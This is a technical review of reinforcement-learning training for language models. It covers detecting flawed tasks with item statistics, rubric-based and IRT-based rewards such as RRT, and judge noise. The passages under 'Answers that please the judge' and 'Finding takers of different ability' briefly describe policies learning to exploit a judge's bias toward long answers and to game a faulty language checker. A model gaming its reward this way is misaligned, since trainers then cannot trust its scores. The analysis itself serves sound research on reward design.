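The score resembles an item-total correlation in which successive versions of the policy are the test takers and the average reward is their total score. But a correlation measures whether a task's reward curve and the average curve rise together, while this score measures how close the two curves are, and the difference matters for flawed tasks.

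| Task's success rate in each pass | LIMR score | Correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.92 | Undefined |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.94 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 | Undefined |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Undefined |

The score removes tasks that are always or never solved. But it would keep a task whose solve rate stays at 0.5, and even one that the policy solves less often as it improves overall, which is the typical sign of a wrong answer key. A trainer who wants to find flawed tasks should also calculate the correlation.

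In a later test, *SPaCe* (2025) applied the same selection score to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 30.7% on GSM8K, but only from 20.0% to 20.3% on MATH500. The advantage may therefore not carry over to very small models.

### Finding faulty questions with item statistics

Professional test developers use discrimination to reject questions automatically. One program described in *Automated item evaluation* (2026) rejects any question with an item-total correlation of 0.05 or less, and any question where a wrong option correlates better with the total score than the official answer does. The second rule is especially useful for catching wrong answer keys because it also points to the answer that is probably right.

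Similar statistics can identify faulty questions in AI benchmarks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks. They calculated each question's average correlation with the others and gave the 50 lowest to human reviewers. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those 50 were faulty. However, faults can be common even among questions that weren't selected this way. About 30% of the first 100 questions in GSM8K were invalid, mostly because of grading problems, such as a checker that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

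Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) compare the statistics more fairly in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. They measured how often each statistic ranks a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
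| IRT difficulty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| IRT discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with the score on the other questions | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The paper introduces the last statistic, which measures how well success on one question predicts success on the others and is negative when success on that question predicts failure on the others. All three measures of discrimination beat difficulty on every benchmark, which is direct evidence that discrimination adds information beyond the pass rate.

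A score of 0.87 is more useful near the ceiling than early in training. Suppose the statistic follows bell curves of equal width for sound and flawed tasks, and the trainer sets a threshold that flags 5% of the sound ones. In the illustration with 1,000 tasks, that threshold flags about 14 flawed tasks and 48 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flags are correct. After the policy masters 95% of the sound tasks, the same threshold, applied to the tasks that remain, still flags about 14 flawed tasks but only two or three sound ones. This assumes that the statistic works equally well on the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if almost every model fails them.

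A low discrimination value doesn't prove that a question is flawed, or show what the flaw is. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports poor discrimination for some MMLU-Pro questions that experts had reviewed. In *BenchBench* (2026), question writers who produced more negatively discriminating questions also tended to have more fatal flaws in their questions, but the human audit found only five flawed questions, too few for a firm conclusion. Someone therefore still has to review the flagged tasks, though a language model can do much of the first reading. In Truong and colleagues' test on GSM8K, OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

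### Tasks that no attempt solves

A task's discrimination is undefined if every model fails it or every model solves it. The testing program in *Automated item evaluation* rejects questions that fewer than 3% of people get right. A training team that did the same would discard the hard tasks it will need later.

But many of these tasks are broken. In Zhang and colleagues' unaudited training set, 74% of the tasks that the model failed in all eight attempts had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two language models compared every check in the tests with the problem description. When either flagged a check, coding agents wrote solutions that followed the description but differed in the flagged detail. The task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a solution. One test, for example, relied on a private function that the description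 never mentioned.

The verdicts aren't perfect. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged details without seeing the verdicts, and both judged that the description left 33 of them open. But repairs support the overall finding. After Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the descriptions, the model solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. One added sentence raised a task from zero successes to seven. However, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

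When a model seems to fail a mathematics task, the checker is often at fault. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a common rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. The checker had usually rejected them over differences in wording, format or notation. Early in one training run, half the tasks appeared to have no correct rollout, but only 35% actually had none. Regrading the rejected answers with a language model is therefore a good first step, and it needs no new rollouts.

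Luo and colleagues had Gemini repair the physics problems for which their grader marked all 72 attempts wrong. Zero passes in 72 attempts is strong evidence of a low pass rate (95% upper limit 4.1%). But only a rule-based checker graded these attempts, while training also used a language model as a judge, so the checker may have rejected correct answers to some of the "unsolved" problems. The repair steps also check the question but not the answer key, so a clear problem with a wrong key could get through.

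When most attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key, *Magistral* drops the task. Yang and colleagues instead replace the key with that answer during training, provided it has become more common over time and was also the most common answer in earlier passes. In a test where half the keys had been replaced by unreachable strings, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the level with only a tenth replaced. The method is risky because a policy can also become more confident in a mistake. Their theory assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong key.

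A task that passes all these checks may simply be hard, and the trainer should keep it for later. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the model began to earn rewards on tasks it had never solved before and that the audit had judged sound, while the flawed tasks stayed unsolved. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) retested tasks that earlier work had labeled unlearnable and found that models did improve on them, at about a third of the normal rate. It also found that such labels are unstable because they rest on too few rollouts.

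### Finding takers of different ability

Measuring how well a task discriminates between stronger and weaker models requires models whose abilities clearly differ. Saved checkpoints are the easiest source, but they may be too similar. In Koyluoglu's runs, ability rose by about 0.28 units, which would raise a sound task's pass rate from 0.465 to 0.535. Detecting that rise would take about 400 rollouts from each checkpoint. After a gain of two units, as in Mistral's run, eight rollouts from each would be enough.

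Checkpoints also share habits learned in training. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Its rewards then rose with its skill, so comparing its checkpoints would suggest that the tasks separate strong models from weak ones. Testing models that had never trained with this checker would reveal the fault, because strong models answering in English would fail as often as weak ones.

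Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. Running that many models is practical near the ceiling, where few tasks need checking. If 3,400 of *DAPO*'s 17,000 tasks remain useful, having 60 models attempt each one once takes 204,000 rollouts, about as many as 25 training batches.

Asking one model to imitate weaker test-takers doesn't work well. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 language models answer English reading questions, both normally and while playing students of low, medium and high ability. Discrimination calculated from all the answers correlated at only 0.23 with the values for real students, and most of that came from differences between the models, not from the roles they played. Predicting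 discrimination directly from the text was worse, with a median correlation of 0.01.

Some teams could calculate a rough discrimination index from rollouts they already have. Microsoft AI, for example, measures every problem's pass rate with four models of different strength.

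## Do finer-grained rewards raise the ceiling?

A right-or-wrong reward can't distinguish between answers that are all correct. But one correct answer may skip a case, explain a step badly or take ten times as many words as another. A reward that reflects such differences could still provide a training signal on tasks the policy always solves. That signal is useful only if the differences are real and matter to the developer.

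### Rubrics and saturated criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer. For a medical question, the answer might have to name the likely cause, warn about a drug interaction and say when to see a doctor. A language model judge checks the criteria, often one at a time, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a right-or-wrong reward is a rubric with one criterion.

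More criteria delay the ceiling. If a policy meets each of ten independent criteria 99% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group are perfect about 45% of the time, compared with 92% for a single criterion. But the ten-criterion rubric also reaches 92% once the policy meets each criterion 99.9% of the time.

A plain average loses much of its ability to distinguish rollouts before that. Suppose the policy always meets eight of the ten criteria and meets each of the other two 90% of the time. Every rollout scores 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Two rollouts tie 69% of the time, compared with 18% when every criterion had a pass rate of one half. In 19% of groups of eight, all the rollouts get the same score. A rollout that misses only the ninth criterion also ties with one that misses only the tenth, even if one mistake is much worse.

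Saturated criteria are common. *RuACT* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions, every response in the group met the criterion in 36% of cases, and none met it in another 25%. Giving such criteria more weight doesn't help, because they add the same amount to every reward and GRPO subtracts the average. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found identical total scores in 24.5% of groups. In 95.5% of those groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so most of the ties were near the top of the scale.

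### How tests score partly correct answers

Test designers have IRT models for answers that earn one of several marks. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, use the graded response model, which gives each mark its own difficulty. In the notation of the two-parameter model, the chance of earning at least mark h is

P(mark ≥ h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_h)))

Here b_h is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of reaching mark h. The chance of earning exactly mark h is the chance of reaching h minus the chance of reaching h + 1. The partial credit model, a common alternative, compares each mark only with the one just below it.

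Suppose an item gives one mark for a correct answer and two if the answer also has a complete explanation, with a = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 3. A test-taker with ability 2 gets no marks 12% of the time, one mark 61% of the time and two marks 27% of the time. Under the graded model, the item information is 0.25, compared with 0.105 if the item were marked only right or wrong.

Extra marks raise the ceiling only if they are harder to earn than the mark for a correct answer. If the designer adds two easier marks for partly correct answers, with difficulties of −4 and −2, the information at ability 2 is still 0.105. Such partial credit helps with tasks the policy mostly fails but adds almost nothing on tasks it nearly always solves.

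Judges may also give scores on a continuous scale. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends IRT to scores between 0 and 1, for testing models rather than training them. If μ is the expected score, the item information is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, where k describes how noisy the scores are. A precise score with k = 0.1 is ten times as informative as a right-or-wrong mark with the same average, but its information still falls toward zero as μ approaches 1.

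### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats each rubric criterion as a test item and each rollout as a test taker. Its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), replaces the plain average of the criterion scores with an estimate of the rollout's overall quality.

1. A small network reads the question and the text of each criterion, then predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
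2. The policy generates eight rollouts, and the judge decides whether each one meets each criterion.
3. For each rollout, RRT finds the quality that best explains its pattern of verdicts, using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This estimate becomes the GRPO reward.
4. After each batch, the network takes one training step to fit the new verdicts, so its predictions can follow the policy as it improves.

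RRT uses the older item curve based on the normal distribution. With the logistic curve, the ranking of rollouts would depend only on the discriminations of the criteria they meet, but with the normal curve it also depends on the criteria's difficulties. The table shows this for a rubric of three equally discriminating criteria (a = 1) with difficulties −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

| Criteria met | Plain average | Inferred quality |
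|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Easy and hard | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The plain average gives the last three rollouts the same score, but RRT ranks the one that missed the easy criterion lowest, because a good answer is very unlikely to miss it.

However, RRT can't separate rollouts with identical verdicts. If all eight meet every criterion, they all get the same estimate. RRT reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on the Medical question set, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on Science.

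The same model can reduce the number of criteria the judge has to check. RRT adds up each unchecked criterion's item information over the group's eight rollouts and sends the most informative criterion to the judge. It then updates the quality estimates and chooses the next one. Criteria that every rollout will probably meet provide little information, so RRT tends to leave them out.

### What the IRT reward gained

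Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. RRT scored higher than the plain weighted average and higher than POW3R and DIVA, two methods that adjust criterion weights according to how much responses differ. The table shows the percentage of criteria met on held-out questions, averaged over the four sets.

| Reward | Criteria judged in training | Average score |
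|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.0 |
| Plain weighted average | All | 73.4 |
| Plain weighted average | Random half | 71.1 |
| POW3R | All | 74.3 |
| RRT, network fixed during training | All | 74.6 |
| RRT, network fixed during training | Most informative 80% | 74.3 |
| RRT, network fixed during training | Most informative half | About 73.4 |
| RRT, network updated during training | All | 75.1 |

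RRT's 1.7-point lead over the plain average comes from one training run per method on each question set. With two other models, the two methods scored about the same: RRT got 59.2 against 59.4 for Qwen3.5-2B, and 53.8 against 53.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage may therefore be specific to one model, or partly luck.

It is also unclear why RRT helped. When Yazdani and colleagues took difficulties from observed pass rates and set every discrimination to 1, the score was at most about 73.6, so most of the gain seems to come from the network's predictions. But the predicted difficulties correlated only moderately with the measured ones (0.38 to 0.48), and estimating discrimination hardly helped predict a rollout's verdict on one criterion from its verdicts on the others.

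The reduction in judging is more convincing. Checking half the criteria cut requests to the judge by 49% on Medical and Science and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%, but it also eliminated the gain over the plain average with full judging. Checking 80% of the criteria kept most of that gain.

### Renewing the rubric during training

Once every response meets a criterion, a trainer can split it into finer ones. *RuACT* has a model propose more detailed "child" criteria and keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't. Half of the original criterion's weight is divided among the child criteria and the original keeps the rest, so the topic counts as much as before.

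A separate judge that gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts still found differences in quality for 71% of saturated criteria. With Qwen3-4B, splitting saturated criteria raised the average over four medical and science benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3, no more than reweighting the original criteria did. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, splitting raised the average from 45.0 to 47.0, compared with 45.3 for reweighting. The full method, which also teaches the policy to meet criteria that no response meets, reached 59.1 with Qwen3-4B and 47.2 with Qwen3-1.7B.

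*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces saturated criteria with new ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with several possible marks for each criterion. When all the scripts in a group of eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares them and writes a new criterion about a remaining difference. In 78% of these updates, the new criteria gave the same eight scripts scores that differed from one another. Of 846 new criteria tracked into the second pass through the data, 24.5% had also saturated.

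Replacing criteria raised the average score from 72.0 to 75.8 over four training runs. New criteria that penalized flaws worked better than ones that rewarded strengths, which reached 74.0. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also scored the final scripts, so its scores could have favored the method. But in a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, people preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

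Chen and colleagues train one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for them. When too many groups of answers have high, nearly equal scores, training switches from answering to rubric writing. A new rubric earns more reward if it widens the score gap between a saved better response and a saved worse one. This method averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for one that switches on a fixed schedule.

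However, the old rubric's scores determine which of the two saved responses counts as better. When those scores were almost equal, the order could be due to chance, and training would then reward new rubrics for exaggerating it. This probably did little harm here, because only about 5% of the pairs were that close, but the risk grows as responses become more alike.

### When the differences are only noise

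Unlike a right-or-wrong checker, which is usually consistent, a language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Yazdani and colleagues' judge checked about 30 criteria per rollout on Medical, and 1.6% of its verdicts differed from the majority of three attempts. If such errors were independent, about 98% of groups of eight flawless answers would contain at least one false verdict. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria, so the real share should be lower, but many flawless groups would still receive mixed scores.

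GRPO then magnifies these errors by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge mistakenly takes one point off one of eight equally good answers, that answer's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group under a right-or-wrong reward. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. They account for 8% of the variance in rewards when real differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, and for 69% when real differences have shrunk to 0.02. The advantages are equally large in both cases, and the effective prompt ratio looks good.

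Not dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates small when the differences are small. Another remedy is to measure the noise. *RAR^2* (2026) collects several verdicts from the judge on each criterion, estimates how reproducible they are and drops unreliable criteria. It reports better results than strong baselines on three benchmarks, though the repeated verdicts add back some of the judge calls that a method like RRT saves.

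Yazdani and colleagues tested how RRT handles noise by adding errors to the verdicts and measuring how well the advantages kept their original direction. RRT did better than the plain average when the errors affected only some criteria, but slightly worse when they were spread evenly over all of them. The normal curve may make errors more harmful near the ceiling. The easier a criterion is for the policy, the more a failure on it lowers the estimated quality, so a judge who wrongly fails a response on a mastered criterion distorts the estimate especially strongly.

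### Answers that please the judge

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors. In the same tests, RRT did worse than the plain average when the judge was too generous to long answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a related problem "vacuous credit" and limits the credit for each criterion to what the response provides and can support.

A judge that ranks existing answers well can still work poorly as a training reward. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a model trained to give each answer a single score was by far the best at ranking on RewardBench2 (86.4, against 49.2 for their rubrics). But the policy trained with it had the lowest average on the other benchmarks (63.5), possibly because training pushes the policy toward unusual answers that RewardBench2 doesn't contain.

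Response length is an easy warning sign to monitor. Qwen3.5-2B's typical response grew by 134% during training with the plain average but by only 22% with RRT, and the scores were about the same. Much of the extra length therefore seems not to have improved the judge's scores.

### Length and cost as secondary rewards

A trainer can also reward short answers directly, as Microsoft AI does with its length penalty. On a solved task, this gives correct answers of different lengths different rewards without needing a judge, and token counts are exact. But under GRPO, even a small penalty can dominate the update.

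Suppose all eight answers to a task are correct, and four use 20% of the maximum length while the other four use 30%. With a pass rate of 1, Microsoft AI's formula gives the shorter answers a reward of 0.95 and the longer ones 0.925. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shorter answers have advantages of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same values that right and wrong answers would get if half were wrong. Reducing the penalty tenfold would not change these advantages, because the division cancels its weight. As more tasks saturate, a larger share of training only teaches the model to be brief.

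This may be what the developer wants, since shorter answers take less compute to generate. But it doesn't teach the policy to solve harder problems, and it may discourage verification steps that are useful on other tasks. Without the division, the advantages would be only ±0.0125, and the weight of the penalty would matter again.

### Measuring the same goal or a new one

A finer reward measures the same goal better when it detects differences that the original criterion was meant to cover. Splitting a criterion usually does this, provided the parts keep its total weight. Replacing a criterion is more likely to change the goal. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had requested, so that criterion was replaced with one that checked whether the story explained its supernatural events. Explaining them may improve the script, but it is a different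 requirement. The old requirement no longer affects the reward, although Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still mostly met earlier requirements.

RRT keeps the criteria but changes how much they count. It treats them all as measures of one underlying quality, so it ignores the points that the rubric's writer assigned. Suppose a warning about a dangerous drug interaction carries the most points, but good and bad answers include it about equally often. That criterion would have low discrimination, and RRT would give it little influence. Ignoring the assigned points did no visible harm on average in Yazdani and colleagues' main experiment, where the score weighted by those points rose as much as the unweighted one. It remains a risk for rubrics in which one criterion matters far more than the rest.

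A finer rubric can create more differences in reward without measuring the intended goal any better. *RuACT* compared its rewards with an independent judge's opinions. Adding child criteria to the original coarse rubric raised agreement from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the child criteria left even fewer responses tied but lowered agreement to 53.6%.
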